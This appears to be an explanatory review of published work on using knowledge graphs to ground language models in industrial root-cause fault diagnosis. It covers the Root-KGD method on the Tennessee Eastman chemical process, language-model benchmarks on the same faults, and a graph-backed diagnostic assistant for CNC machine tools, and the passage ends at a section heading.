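# Knowledge graphs as grounding for language models in industrial root-cause diagnosis: what the published evidence shows

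## How a knowledge graph can guide a language model in fault diagnosis

Root-cause diagnosis is the search for the fault that started a chain of symptoms in a machine, a plant or a production line. Engineers have long done this by hand, using drawings, sensor histories, maintenance records and experience. In recent years some have passed part of the work to large language models and given those models a knowledge graph, which stores facts as typed links between named things, such as "pump P1 feeds valve V1". The graph is meant to provide grounding, so that the model's answer depends on supplied records and not on its memory alone, though a grounded answer can still be wrong. The field is young. A systematic review, *How can the integration of AI large language models and knowledge graph …* (2026), covers 37 studies, of which 11 are from 2025, more than from any other year.

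### What root-cause diagnosis asks for

*Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC), defines a fault as an unpermitted deviation of some property of a system from its acceptable condition. A symptom is a change in something observable, and the engineer has to infer the fault from the symptoms.

Diagnosis can refer to several tasks. Fault detection establishes that something is wrong, and since when. Fault classification names the type of fault from a fixed list, for instance "loss of flow". Fault localisation names the component or signal where the fault began. Root-cause diagnosis separates the initial fault from the symptoms that followed, and a full answer also gives the propagation path, the chain of links along which the effects spread. According to *Knowledge-Graph-Guided Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Explainable Root Cause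 Analysis* (Ouarrad, Abboush and Rausch, 2026), most automated methods establish whether a fault has occurred and of what type, but not where it is or why that location is the likely origin. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026), a study of cloud software rather than machinery, asks for location, type and path together, since a program may name the right component and still explain the failure incorrectly.

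Fault diagnosis is hard because a fault's effects spread through connected equipment. A pump that loses power disturbs the valve after it and then the tank after that, and the only sensor may be on the tank. The size of a deviation also doesn't reliably indicate its origin. In *Plant-wide fault and disturbance screening*, Streicher and Sandrock (2019) note that other equipment and control loops in chemical plants can amplify a disturbance far from its source. They add that practitioners often see systematic elimination as the only feasible method, although it takes many engineering hours and can itself upset the process.

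In one recording from an electric-vehicle test bench, Ouarrad and colleagues placed a fault in the high-voltage battery, a location represented by the battery's voltage signal. The battery's temperature had a deviation score of 15.87, while its voltage and the voltage on the DC link, which carries the battery's power onward, each scored 5.20. Ranking the signals by deviation would therefore have put temperature first, ahead of the signal for the fault's location. In *Root-KGD*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024) make the same point about statistical scores that measure how much each variable contributes to an alarm. Variables with high scores narrow the search, but they are not necessarily the root cause.

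### What the graph holds

The introductory text *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) defines a knowledge graph broadly as a network of data that conveys knowledge of the real world, with nodes for the things of interest and edges for the relations between them. A single fact is a triple of a first entity, a relation and a second entity, such as (P1, feeds, V1).

Many knowledge graphs also have an ontology, the list of permitted entity and relation types. The definition in *Data Overdose?* (2025) also includes the rules for how those types may combine. An ontology might allow a pump to feed a valve but forbid a sensor to feed a tank, so software can reject facts that break the rules. A false fact can still pass this check. For example, "P1 feeds V2" is allowed even if the pipe from pump P1 runs to valve V1.

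Industrial graphs hold three kinds of content, often mixed together. One kind, topology links, records physical, electrical or signal connections between parts. Chen and colleagues' graph, for example, connects devices and process streams to one another and links each one to the measured variables that indicate its condition. Another kind, causal links, records that one fault or condition can cause another, as when a loss of voltage stops a pump. Streicher and Sandrock trace cause-and-effect graphs of chemical processes back to around 1980, long before language models.

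The third kind is expert fault records, which often start as tables. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list in advance how each step of a process can fail, why, and with what result. *Fault Cause Identification across Manufacturing Lines* (Okazaki, Kaminishi and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical row, in which the process step is component placement, the failure is misalignment, the cause is incorrect robot teaching (someone has programmed the robot's positions wrongly), the effect is assembly failure, and the recommendation is to review the teaching procedure. Each pair of neighbouring cells can become a triple. *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026) instead starts from reusable templates, which link common valve faults such as "stuck closed" and pump faults such as cavitation to their symptoms, causes and safety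 actions.

### Tracing two symptoms to one cause

A small invented installation is enough to show what such records are good for. Its graph contains five triples:

- E1 powers P1
- E1 powers F1
- P1 feeds V1
- V1 feeds T1
- L1 measures T1

E1 is an electrical supply, P1 a pump, F1 a fan, V1 a valve, T1 a tank and L1 the tank's level sensor. L1 reads low and F1 has stopped.

Diagnosis starts with the low reading and follows the links backwards, from effect towards possible cause. In "powers" and "feeds" relations, the first entity influences the second, but in "measures" relations the second influences the first, because the tank's level determines the sensor's reading. Software that traces faults therefore needs a rule for the direction of influence in every relation type.

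| Link followed backwards | Candidate it adds | How a fault there would lower the reading |
|---|---|---|
| (starting point) | L1 | The sensor itself is faulty |
| L1 measures T1 | T1 | The tank leaks |
| V1 feeds T1 | V1 | The valve has stuck closed |
| P1 feeds V1 | P1 | The pump has failed |
| E1 powers P1 | E1 | The pump has no power |

That gives five candidates for the low reading. The stopped fan has only two, because the single link into F1 comes from E1: either the fan has failed or its supply has. Write C(x) for the set of candidates behind symptom x, and the comparison takes one line:

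C(L1) ∩ C(F1) = {L1, T1, V1, P1, E1} ∩ {F1, E1} = {E1}

E1 is the only item in the graph that could cause both symptoms by itself. Two independent faults could still have occurred on the same morning, such as a broken fan and a fault in the sensor, tank, valve or pump. A cause that nobody recorded, such as a control signal that shuts down both P1 and F1, cannot appear among the candidates. The trace provides a good hypothesis that is easy to test. A technician can measure the voltage at E1 or check whether P1 is running. If P1 is running, the supply does not explain the low tank, and the search returns to the other four candidates.

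The check is necessary because a topology link shows only that a fault could travel along it. The valve may have been closed, or the tank may hold enough reserve to cover a stopped pump. *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes the same problem in control logic. A controller in a gas power plant contains thousands of small logic blocks, and one of them might output "true" when A or D holds, B is false and C is true. All four inputs are linked to the block, but while B is true, the output stays false whatever A does. Fu and Gabriel therefore use a backward trace only to show which conditions could have caused a trip, an automatic protective shutdown. Measurements from the time of the event are needed to identify which one did.

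### Why a language model is a risk on its own

A language model's training data may well have included the general pattern that low tank levels often go with stuck valves and failed pumps. Without the graph, though, the model has no information that the fan in this installation shares a supply with the pump. *Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bonifati, Fang and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual gaps as domain knowledge, current information and proprietary knowledge, and a plant's wiring belongs to all three. Fu and Gabriel write that no two plants have identical configurations.

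The model's answers don't show that these facts are missing. An answer that wrongly blames V1 reads as well as one that correctly blames E1, and a technician who follows it will dismantle a working valve while the failed supply goes unrepaired. In a power plant, blaming the wrong component can misdirect the response to an incident.

In *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language*, Klymenko (2026) tested four small language models that a plant could run on its own hardware. Given the evidence from 260 simulated incidents, the models had to decide whether the process had changed, an instrument had failed or the data had been corrupted on the way. They were right in 47 to 59% of cases, while the fixed detection rules that had produced the evidence were right in 90%.

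Larger models do better, but they still fall short of a specialist statistical model. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven large language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on simulated faults in a chemical plant. Unaided, they named the right fault class in 64.67% of cases. With the specialist model's prediction in the prompt, they reached 77.43%, but the specialist alone achieved 83.33%, so they did not make full use of the prediction. Kim's prompts already described the plant's variables, subsystems and possible faults, so a lack of plant facts cannot fully explain the errors. Both experiments tested classification, a narrower task than tracing a fault to its origin, and neither supplied a knowledge graph. Still, they are a reason to choose carefully which diagnostic tasks to give the model, even when the records are good.

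### Text retrieval and graph retrieval

The usual way to supply a language model with missing facts is text retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages similar to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. Given a question about the low level in T1, it would probably find the manual pages on the tank and its sensor. It could easily miss a wiring list that mentions only E1, P1 and F1, because the list shares hardly any words with the question. Graph retrieval instead finds the relevant part of a knowledge graph. It can start at L1 and follow recorded links to E1 in four steps, however the question is phrased. Okazaki and colleagues see another weakness of text retrieval on production lines, where matching by similar wording ignores the order of the process steps.

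Graph retrieval does not always outperform text retrieval. In tests on general texts, *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) reports that text retrieval recovered 83.2% of the necessary evidence for simple questions about novels, and that graphs showed an advantage as questions grew more complex. *LinearRAG* (2025) reports that the material retrieved by plain text retrieval scored 62.87% for relevance to the question, compared with 36.86 to 54.61% for graph methods, which had followed weak links to unrelated passages. *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, 2025) also reports that each method has distinct strengths.

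It is uncertain how far this applies to a factory. Programs built those graphs from ordinary prose, and a link from a wiring diagram is much more reliable than a link between two topics in a novel. On the other hand, root-cause questions are the kind that need several connected facts. Noise also remains a problem. If E1 supplied three hundred machines, a search that collected all its neighbours would make the one relevant fan hard to find.

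### Five ways to divide the work

Published classifications of these systems differ. The review of 37 studies separates language models that help build graphs from graphs that ground language models. Ouarrad and colleagues distinguish three lines of work by how the graph reaches the model. Grouping systems by which component traces a fault to its cause is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a diagnosis, and it gives five arrangements in the literature. Many systems combine two or more of them.

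The simplest method is to write the graph out as text and put it in the prompt. Riddell and colleagues include this method in their cloud-software study. The model receives all the alerts together with the system graph, as a bulleted list or in the JSON data format, and has to answer in one pass. It must carry out every step of the E1 trace itself. It can skip a link, follow "measures" in the wrong direction, or invent a connection that is not on the list. It can also stop at P1, since a failed pump already sounds like a cause. Ouarrad and colleagues reduce the model's work by having ordinary software rank the candidate locations first. Size is another obstacle. The graph of one plant in Fu and Gabriel's study has 402,240 links, which at ten words a link is about four million words for every question.

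Graph retrieval cuts this down to the part that seems relevant, which may be a single node, a path or a larger piece of the network. *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis for CNC* (2025) applies this method to computer-controlled machine tools. The model still has to reason correctly over what it receives, and the selection can also fail. If the search goes only two links out from L1, for example, the prompt contains the tank and the valve but nothing about the supply. *TRIAGE* (2026) points out that a failed retrieval is hard to notice because the model can fill the gap from its own memory and still produce a plausible answer.

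In a third arrangement, ordinary software traces the links in the graph. The model reads the engineer's question and makes a tool call, which is a request for the software to run a defined operation, such as "trace upstream", on a named component and return the result. The model then puts the result into words. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2025) uses this arrangement for fault questions about a nuclear plant's feedwater system, and keeps graph retrieval for general questions about how the system works. The software will not skip a link, but the model can still choose the wrong operation, or request a trace from L1 and not from F1, in which case the two sets of candidates are never compared.

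A knowledge graph can also supply the wrong component, because industrial names repeat. In a single gas-turbine controller, Fu and Gabriel found the block name RUNG_1 in more than 150 contexts. Their software shows the user the possible matches instead of picking one. They also warn that the model's explanation may contain errors even when the evidence behind it matches the graph exactly.

Some researchers train the model on the graph's content, so that the facts influence its answers without a lookup. Zhao, Tao and colleagues (2024) use prefix-tuning for faults in aircraft assembly, which trains a small set of numbers placed ahead of the model's normal input. The model stays unchanged, which reduces the computation needed. Chen and colleagues mention another project in aerospace manufacturing, which fine-tuned a language model with a causal graph of quality problems. However, training does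 not store triples as separate records. A model could reproduce "E1 powers P1" correctly but lose "E1 powers F1", and the reader would have nothing to check the answer against. If an electrician later moves the fan to another supply, someone has to correct the graph and repeat the training.

In the last arrangement, the language model builds the graph and a different method reasons over it. Okazaki and colleagues use a language model to extract actions, states, components and parameters from the FMEA worksheets of several production lines. A graph neural network, which learns from the connections in a graph, then ranks the possible causes of a new failure. Because the language model doesn't do the ranking, its fluency can't make a bad diagnosis more convincing, but it can still introduce errors when it builds the graph. If it misreads a worksheet row, it adds a false link, which carries the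 error into every later diagnosis that uses it. Omissions can also cause errors. Marandi and colleagues, who also build their graph with a language model, caution that losing one important node can break a chain of reasoning. In the small installation, if the model had missed "E1 powers F1", the two sets of candidates would no longer overlap, and even a correct trace would end in two unrelated faults.

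## Chemical process faults: what a graph achieves without a language model

A graph and a conventional algorithm may find the origin of a fault without a language model. If so, a language model can add an explanation but little accuracy. Root-KGD, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2024, tests this directly on process equipment.

Root-KGD combines a statistical score, a knowledge graph and a fixed rule for how faults spread. It contains no language model, so Marandi and colleagues are mistaken when they write, in reviewing earlier work, that it improves root-cause identification "by guiding LLM reasoning through formalized domain knowledge".

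### A simulated plant with known faults

Recordings from real plants rarely include a confirmed cause for a fault, so many researchers use the Tennessee Eastman process (TEP), a simulation of a chemical plant that Downs and Vogel introduced in 1993. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists its five main units as a reactor, a condenser, a compressor, a vapour-liquid separator and a stripper. Gases A, C, D and E react to form the liquids G and H. The process also contains an inert gas, B, and a by-product, F. Control loops keep running during a fault, so when one feed drops, controllers move valves elsewhere to compensate.

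*SensorSCAN* (2022) lists 20 predefined faults, 15 of which have known causes. They include sudden steps, random variation, a slow drift in the reaction and sticking valves. Researchers number them IDV(1), IDV(2) and so on. Chen and colleagues tested four of these faults and three from the Multiphase Flow Facility (MFF) at Cranfield University. The MFF is a rig that sends water, oil and air through pressurised pipes and then separates them.

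### How Root-KGD ranks possible causes

Root-KGD starts with the sensor data. A statistical model of normal operation captures how the plant's variables usually move together. Each new sample leaves a residual, the part that does not fit this pattern. For every variable, the software calculates how much of the squared residual would disappear if that variable alone could take a better-fitting value. This is the reconstruction-based contribution:

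contribution of variable i = rᵢ² / cᵢ

Here rᵢ is the variable's entry in the residual, and cᵢ is a constant from the statistical model that corrects for how strongly a deviation in that variable shows up in rᵢ. Chen and colleagues average the contributions over the first 100 samples after the fault begins, which gives a pattern of disturbance across the plant.

The graph comes from existing knowledge of the process. For TEP it has 77 nodes (5 devices, 14 streams, 7 substances and 51 variables) and 273 triples, such as (Stream 6, Output, Reactor), (Stream 1, Contain, A) and (Reactor, State, Reactor pressure). Seven triples record chemical reactions, for instance (A, Generate, G). No triple in the graph records a known fault or its symptoms, so the software cannot look up the answer.

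Instead, it takes each node in turn, supposes that the fault began there, and simulates the spread. When node h passes the fault to node t along a relation r, node t gains

Δsₜ = sₕ × exp(−σdᵣ) × 1/Nₕ

where sₕ is the amount of fault at h, dᵣ is the loss assigned to that type of relation, σ is a scaling constant and Nₕ is the number of times h has received the fault. The last factor keeps the total from growing without limit as the fault circulates. With the TEP settings, and leaving that factor aside, a fault keeps about 90% of its strength between a device and its sensor, 74% along an "Output" link, 61% between a stream and a substance in it, and 14% through a reaction. Each relation also has a delay, so that the fault reaches a device's own sensors before it moves on to the next device.

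The simulation gives one number per variable, and so do the observed contributions. If S is the simulated list and C the observed one, the root-cause score of the starting node is their cosine similarity:

score = (S · C) / (‖S‖ ‖C‖)

If three variables have observed contributions of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, a starting node whose simulated fault reaches them with strengths 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 scores 0.99. Another node, with strengths 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, scores 0.63. The score depends on the relative strengths across the variables, not their overall magnitude, so devices and streams can be candidates even though they have no contribution of their own. A score of 0.56 means a moderate match and should not be read as a 56% probability that the node is the root cause.

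### The seven fault cases

In IDV(1), the ratio of A to C changes suddenly in stream 4, which feeds both gases into the plant. Chen and colleagues accept either of two variables as correct: x4, the measured flow of that feed, or x45, the corresponding control variable. The highest data-only score goes to x50, the stripper's steam valve in the standard numbering, and neither x4 nor x45 scores high. With the graph, x4 ranks first at 0.560 and x45 second at 0.557. Stream 4 also ranks first among the devices and streams. This is the best result in the study because the software found a cause that the data-only score had missed.

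IDV(4) is a step change in the temperature of the cooling water entering the reactor. No sensor measures that temperature, so Chen and colleagues accept x51, the flow of cooling water, as the correct answer, because the control system adjusts it in response. The data-only score already ranked x51 first. Adding the graph left x51 in first place and identified stream 12, the cooling-water stream, as the location.

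In IDV(6), the supply of A in stream 1 falls. The data-only score again correctly identified x44, the control variable for that feed. Adding the graph raised the measured flow, x1, to second place and put stream 1 well ahead of every other location.

In IDV(12), the temperature of the condenser's cooling water varies randomly, and no sensor measures it either. Chen and colleagues accept the separator temperature, x11, as the nearest available variable, and both methods rank it first. Among the locations, the separator and stream 14, which leaves the condenser, tie for first. The condenser ranks below them, tied with stream 7, so an engineer following the ranking would search the right part of the plant but would not start with the condenser.

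The MFF results are similar. In case 3, the inlet of the top separator is blocked. Both methods pick x7, the pressure difference across the inlet valve, and the graph method also identifies the valve, tied with its stream. In case 6, pressure rises undesirably after someone opens a bridging valve between two pipes, and both methods pick x24, the pressure in the affected pipe. Case 5 is slugging, in which liquid collects at the bottom of a vertical pipe and blocks the air. The data-only score picks x10, the flow rate at the top of the pipe, while the graph method correctly picks x6, the pressure difference along the pipe.

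Chen and colleagues also ran two standard methods for finding causal links in data. Granger causality tests whether the past of one variable helps predict another, and transfer entropy measures how much information passes from one variable to another over time.

| Fault | Accepted | Data-only score | Granger causality | Transfer entropy | Root-KGD | Lead over best other variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
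| IDV(1) | x4 or x45 | x50 | unclear | x45 | x4 | 0.036 |
| IDV(4) | x51 | x51 | x25 | unclear | x51 | 0.015 |
| IDV(6) | x1 or x44 | x44 | x1 | x1 | x44 | 0.091 |
| IDV(12) | x11 | x11 | x38 | x35 | x11 | 0.001 |
| MFF 3 | x7 | x7 | x10, x17 | x23 | x7 | 0.138 |
| MFF 5 | x6 | x10 | x15 | unclear | x6 | 0.021 |
| MFF 6 | x24 | x24 | wrong | wrong | x24 | 0.358 |

The last column gives the gap between Root-KGD's first choice and the highest-scoring variable that Chen and colleagues do not accept as correct.

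### How much of this is due to the graph

Root-KGD's leading variable is right in all seven cases, compared with two for transfer entropy and one for Granger causality. Only the comparison with the data-only score shows what the graph contributed, because that score is Root-KGD without the graph. It is right in five cases, so adding the graph corrected the leading variable in two cases and made it wrong in none.

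According to *Graph-Free Root Cause Analysis* (2026), methods that rank candidates by score alone usually assume that the root cause is the variable with the highest anomaly score. This assumption holds in five of these seven cases. It fails for IDV(1) and the slugging fault, and in both cases a graph of physical connections was enough to correct the error.

Root-KGD's other contribution is to name a device or stream, which tells a technician where to go. Faults can also be located without a graph. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*, trained a neural network to classify TEP faults and calculated which variables had most influenced each decision. These variables helped them identify the part of the plant where the fault occurred, but they relied on their own knowledge of the process to interpret them. Root-KGD has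 such knowledge in its graph and produces the location automatically.

There are several reasons to be careful with the seven-out-of-seven result. Chen and colleagues don't explain why they chose these faults, which include only four of the 15 TEP faults with known causes. The settings also differ between the two plants. The loss on an "Output" link is 3 for TEP and 5 for MFF, its delay is 5 rounds for TEP and 1 for MFF, and the loss between a stream and its substances is 5 for TEP and 10 for MFF. Chen and colleagues report no test of how the rankings change with other values, and the lead in IDV(12), only 0.609 to 0.608, could easily disappear. An engineer with a third plant would also not know which settings to use.

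The correct answers are also less certain than the table suggests. For the reactor's cooling water, Chen and colleagues accept the flow that the control system adjusts. By the same reasoning, the answer for the condenser would be its cooling-water flow, x52, which Root-KGD ranks only seventh. For IDV(1), Huang, Shah and colleagues, in *Physics and Data Collaborative Root Cause Analysis* (2024), name the stripper pressure, x16, as the true cause, on the grounds that the altered feed acts directly on the stripper. Root-KGD ranks x16 ninth, so its most impressive result would count as a failure by their standard. For IDV(6), however, *ABIGX* (2023) accepts the same two variables as Chen and colleagues.

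The causal methods did worse than Root-KGD even though two details of the comparison favoured them. They had to choose among only about eight variables, while Root-KGD ranked every node in the graph. For IDV(1) and the slugging case, Chen and colleagues also added the correct variables to that short list by hand. Causal methods generally need long recordings, and Chen and colleagues present Root-KGD as suitable for live use partly because it does not. However, the 100 samples it uses would cover five hours at the three-minute interval in Huang and colleagues' TEP data.

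### Language models on the same plant

Experiments with language models on TEP faults use different tasks from Root-KGD, and most give the model knowledge of the plant as text or give it none. Two studies from 2024 include faults from Chen and colleagues' set of four.

Huang and colleagues first used a neural network to produce a list of suspect variables. Five copies of GPT-3.5 then debated the order of the list over several rounds, and a copy could vote for its own opinion only if another copy had shared it. Over 12 faults, the average rank of the true cause improved from 1.99 to 1.09, where 1 is perfect. The models received no graph, but a graph may have been unnecessary because Huang and colleagues state that GPT-3.5's training data included the extensive literature on TEP. An ordinary factory has no such literature, so the gain may not carry over.

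*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) gave GPT-4o and o1-preview a written description of the plant, the six variables that contributed most to the alarm, and a list of 15 possible causes. The alarm detected 11 of 15 faults. GPT-4o included the right cause among its three answers for 7 of those 11 faults, and o1-preview did so for 9. Their first answers were right for 4 and 5 faults, respectively. The scoring is generous because it also accepts a fault that affects the same quantity in a different way, such as a step change instead of random variation.

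| Fault | Root-KGD | Huang: network alone | Huang: network and GPT-3.5 | Khan: GPT-4o | Khan: o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDV(1) | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | not in top three | 2 |
| IDV(4) | 1 | 6.0 | 1.7 | no alarm | no alarm |
| IDV(6) | 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| IDV(12) | 1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |

The table shows the rank of the correct answer, but the columns measure slightly different things. Root-KGD and Huang and colleagues rank variables, with different answer keys for IDV(1), while Khan and colleagues ask for a cause from a list. On these four faults, Root-KGD, an algorithm with a small graph and no stored literature on TEP, did at least as well as the language models of its year. These results do not show that it beats language models in general.

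The models' mistakes also show where a graph might help. For IDV(1), both GPT-4o and o1-preview ranked the loss of feed A, IDV(6), first. The two faults start in different places, stream 4 and stream 1, but the control system's response to IDV(1) also disturbs the A feed. Root-KGD separates them, with 0.556 for stream 4 and 0.520 for stream 1. Newer models can make the same error. In one example from Kim's 2026 study, Qwen 3.8 twice misidentified IDV(1) as IDV(6), and did not change its answer after a specialist statistical model had classified the fault as IDV(1).

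In another of Khan and colleagues' cases, IDV(10), the temperature of feed C varies at random, but none of the six variables in the prompt relates directly to it. The model, o1-preview, gave a coherent and chemically plausible explanation, but it wrongly attributed all six deviations to a slow decline in the reaction. A plant description cannot make up for missing evidence, and a graph would face the same limit if it received equally uninformative measurements.

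Kim's study is the most useful test of current models. It also shows why the models were less accurate than the specialist whose predictions they were given. In 295 instances the specialist was right and the unaided model was wrong, and in 140 of these the model stayed wrong after seeing the correct prediction. In the 99 instances where the unaided model was right and the specialist was wrong, the model switched to the specialist's answer only 15 times. Always choosing the better of the two answers would have given an accuracy of 92.76%. If models treat a graph algorithm's output the same way, a correct ranking from something like Root-KGD could still lead to a wrong report.

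In some designs the language model can do little to improve or worsen the diagnosis. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, had it call a neural-network classifier and write up the result for an operator. If the classifier's confidence was below 95%, the model was to call a group of classifiers and mention the alternatives. On difficult TEP faults the single classifier reached 68.04% and the group 73.67%, so any accuracy in the reports comes mainly from these tools.

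Results from a different simulated chemical process are more favourable to language models. In *OperAItor* (2026), a rule-based program ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. GPT-5 mini outperformed the rules even though rules written for a plant are a stronger baseline than a general statistical method. None of these systems included a knowledge graph.

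### The missing comparison

None of these experiments ran the same language model with and without a description of how the plant's parts connect. Khan and colleagues removed the list of 15 causes, and both models then named a correct or related cause for 8 of the 11 faults, but the plant description stayed in the prompt. Kim also used the same plant description in every run. The gap extends beyond TEP. *TraceBench* (2026), which sets diagnostic tasks in simulated systems, notes that existing time-series question sets do not directly test whether a model can use knowledge of a particular system.

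Two smaller tests by Kim come close. One grouped the same TEP measurements by subsystem and pathway to test whether this made models less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice. The difference was 1.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range that included zero. The other test used recordings of damaged bearings and added new facts, including the vibration frequencies to expect and the type of damage each indicates. With these facts, models abandoned correct diagnoses less often, by about 25 percentage points on average. The two tests used different equipment, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that models benefit more from facts that link evidence to causes than from a tidier layout. Most links in Root-KGD's graph record only what is connected to what.

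### Other ways to diagnose from a graph

Root-KGD's spreading rule returns a match score, but a maintenance engineer may prefer a probability, which a Bayesian network provides. The network stores how likely each cause is and how likely each symptom is given its causes, and it updates these figures as observations arrive. Naghdi Pour, Kruit and colleagues, in *Knowledge Representation and Engineering for Smart Diagnosis of Cyber Physical Systems* (2024), propose generating such networks automatically from a fault graph for Canon and Philips machines. They would also link the graph to fault trees, which, unlike a plain causal link, can express that a failure needs two events at once or a certain humidity. The paper reports no results for this proposal, which would also need a source for the probabilities. Engineers' logbooks are patchy, and some entries say only "done". Marandi and colleagues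 cite a study of rotating machinery in which Bayesian inference over a graph reached 91.1% accuracy with some data missing.

Engineers can also learn the graph from sensor data instead of building it themselves, but the evidence on TEP is mixed. In *A Gradient-based Causal Discovery Framework with Applications to Complex Industrial Processes* (2025), the best methods recovered the plant's causal links with only a few errors, while others added many false links or missed true ones. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (2026) reports that a neural network detected faults reliably, but the connections it learned did not match the plant's physical layout. A network can therefore detect faults well without learning an accurate graph, and tracing a fault along its connections could send a technician to the wrong equipment. As future work, the study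 proposes combining the learned connections with ones from known process physics.

A language model can also improve a graph in advance, leaving the graph to make each diagnosis alone. *EvoCause* (2026) tests this on alarms in telecommunications networks, not on industrial machinery. The model proposes changes to a causal graph, and ordinary code rejects invalid ones and keeps the version that best explains past incidents with known causes. On synthetic data, these edits raised the share of incidents with an exactly correct set of root causes by 9.4 percentage points. On data from a real network, replacing the alarm names with meaningless codes lowered that share by 8 points, so part of the benefit came from the meaning of the names.

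## Machine tools and aircraft assembly: retrieving past fault records from a graph

Root-KGD's graph contains no record of any past fault. Many systems with a language model instead fill the graph with past faults, recording the symptoms engineers saw, the causes they found and the remedies they applied. When a new fault occurs, software finds the records that match its description, and the model writes an answer from them. According to the review *How can the integration of AI large language models and knowledge graph*, research on combining language models with knowledge graphs has concentrated on a few kinds of equipment, including machine tools.

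The design suits factories where the same faults recur. An engineer who has never seen a particular alarm can use the record of a colleague's repair from three years earlier. The risk is that a fault with the same symptoms as an earlier one may have a different cause.

### A graph of alarms, causes and remedies

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Fault Diagnosis for CNC Through the Integration of Large Language Models*, built such a system for computer numerical control (CNC) machine tools, which follow a program to cut and shape parts. It runs in an app from Huazhong CNC, a Chinese maker of machine-tool controls. A user scans a QR code to connect to the machine, the app reads the current alarm, and the user can then ask questions.

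The graph has seven entity types. The right-hand column follows an invented fault through them.

| Entity type | Example |
|---|---|
| Equipment | Milling machine M3 |
| Equipment module | X-axis drive |
| Parameter | Servo gain, which sets how strongly the motor corrects its position |
| Alarm | "X-axis position error too large" |
| Phenomenon (symptom) | The X axis vibrates |
| Cause | The drive belt is loose |
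| Solution | Tighten the belt |

Much of the raw material is text that engineers wrote for each other. Liu and colleagues had about 500 fault cases and about 5,000 work orders, the reports engineers fill in after a repair. Because work orders vary in quality and follow no fixed structure, Liu and colleagues used a language model to extract the symptom, cause and solution from each one, following a template. Experts then reviewed the cleaned results. Liu and colleagues do not report how many entries the experts had to correct, so it is hard to tell how well the extraction would work without expert review.

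Other knowledge comes from the machine's control program. Many of these programs are ladder diagrams, in which each rung is a row of switches leading to an output. Switches in series must all be closed to turn the output on, but only one of a set of parallel switches needs to be. Suppose a rung raises a coolant alarm when the pump has received a start command and either the flow switch detects no flow or the motor's overload relay has tripped. Liu and colleagues convert the rung to text and extract the action (start the pump) and the conditions (no flow, overload) as nodes, which they connect to the alarm and its solution. None of the seven entity types represents "and" or "or", so unless the links carry that information, the graph cannot show whether one condition is enough to trigger the alarm.

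The finished graph has 1,549 entities and 1,334 relationships. It must therefore have at least 215 unconnected pieces, because each relationship can join at most two pieces into one. The average piece has about seven entities at most. Root-KGD's graph, by contrast, has 273 triples for 77 nodes. The machine-tool graph is mostly a collection of short case histories, and software cannot follow links from one piece to another. If two alarms in separate pieces have a common cause, the graph does not show the connection.

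The graph covers 37 parameter faults, involving 63 parameters. For these faults, the app can send the suspect settings to the machine, whose control system can then check and change them. This is convenient, but if the diagnosis is wrong, the user may change a setting on a machine whose real problem is mechanical.

### A conversation as a walk through the graph

The system first determines whether a message asks about an alarm code, describes a symptom or gives feedback on an earlier answer. For an alarm or a symptom, it finds the matching entity and the subgraph around it, which contains the recorded causes and their solutions. In the invented example, a user types "the X axis vibrates", and the subgraph contains two paths:

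- X axis vibrates → loose drive belt → tighten the belt
- X axis vibrates → worn bearing → replace the bearing

The model suggests checking the belt. The user replies that the belt is tight, so the system leaves that path and tries the bearing. Each turn of the conversation is a step through the graph, and the prompt restricts which paths the model may take.

This is an advantage over text retrieval, where a search for passages similar to "the belt is tight" could well return more passages about belts, which the user has just ruled out. In the graph, the same reply eliminates one branch and leaves the other. The language model still has to understand the reply, and a vague one such as "belt looks okay I think" may lead it to eliminate the branch containing the actual cause.

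Sensor data can narrow the choice before the conversation begins. The machine's recorder keeps data from the ten seconds before an alarm, including temperature, vibration and current. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on several typical faults, and the system can use the module or alarm it identifies to filter the subgraph. If worn bearings and loose belts produce different vibrations, this could save the user a check. But a wrong classification could remove the correct path, and the user could not then reach it by answering questions.

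### What the machine-tool tests measured

Liu and colleagues ran two tests, only one of which involved diagnosis. The other was a set of 200 multiple-choice questions on CNC terms, functions and operating procedures, each with one correct option and three based on common mistakes. They used it and two general benchmarks to compare five small language models of 6 to 9 billion parameters, without the graph. They chose a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7b-Instruct, partly because a small model runs faster and can serve more machines at once.

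For the diagnostic test, the complete system answered questions about 41 common fault scenarios. Experienced engineers rated the answers, and Liu and colleagues converted the ratings to a percentage. As the system learned, its score passed that of an engineer with two years' experience. This is encouraging for a model small enough to run on a company's own hardware, and that level of experience is a sensible standard for a tool meant to help less experienced staff.

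The result is weaker evidence for the graph because Liu and colleagues describe no run in which the same model answered the 41 questions without it. They also don't say how many engineers set the two-year standard, or whether the raters knew which answers came from software. Each question is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so different ratings on four of them could change the score by almost ten points.

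The improvement over time could show how much the added knowledge helps if the test faults were kept separate from it, but Liu and colleagues do not describe how they kept the two apart. If engineers corrected the answers to some of the 41 scenarios and those corrections entered the graph, a higher score the next time would show that the system can retrieve a correction, but not that it had become better at diagnosing faults in general.

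### Learning from users who say nothing

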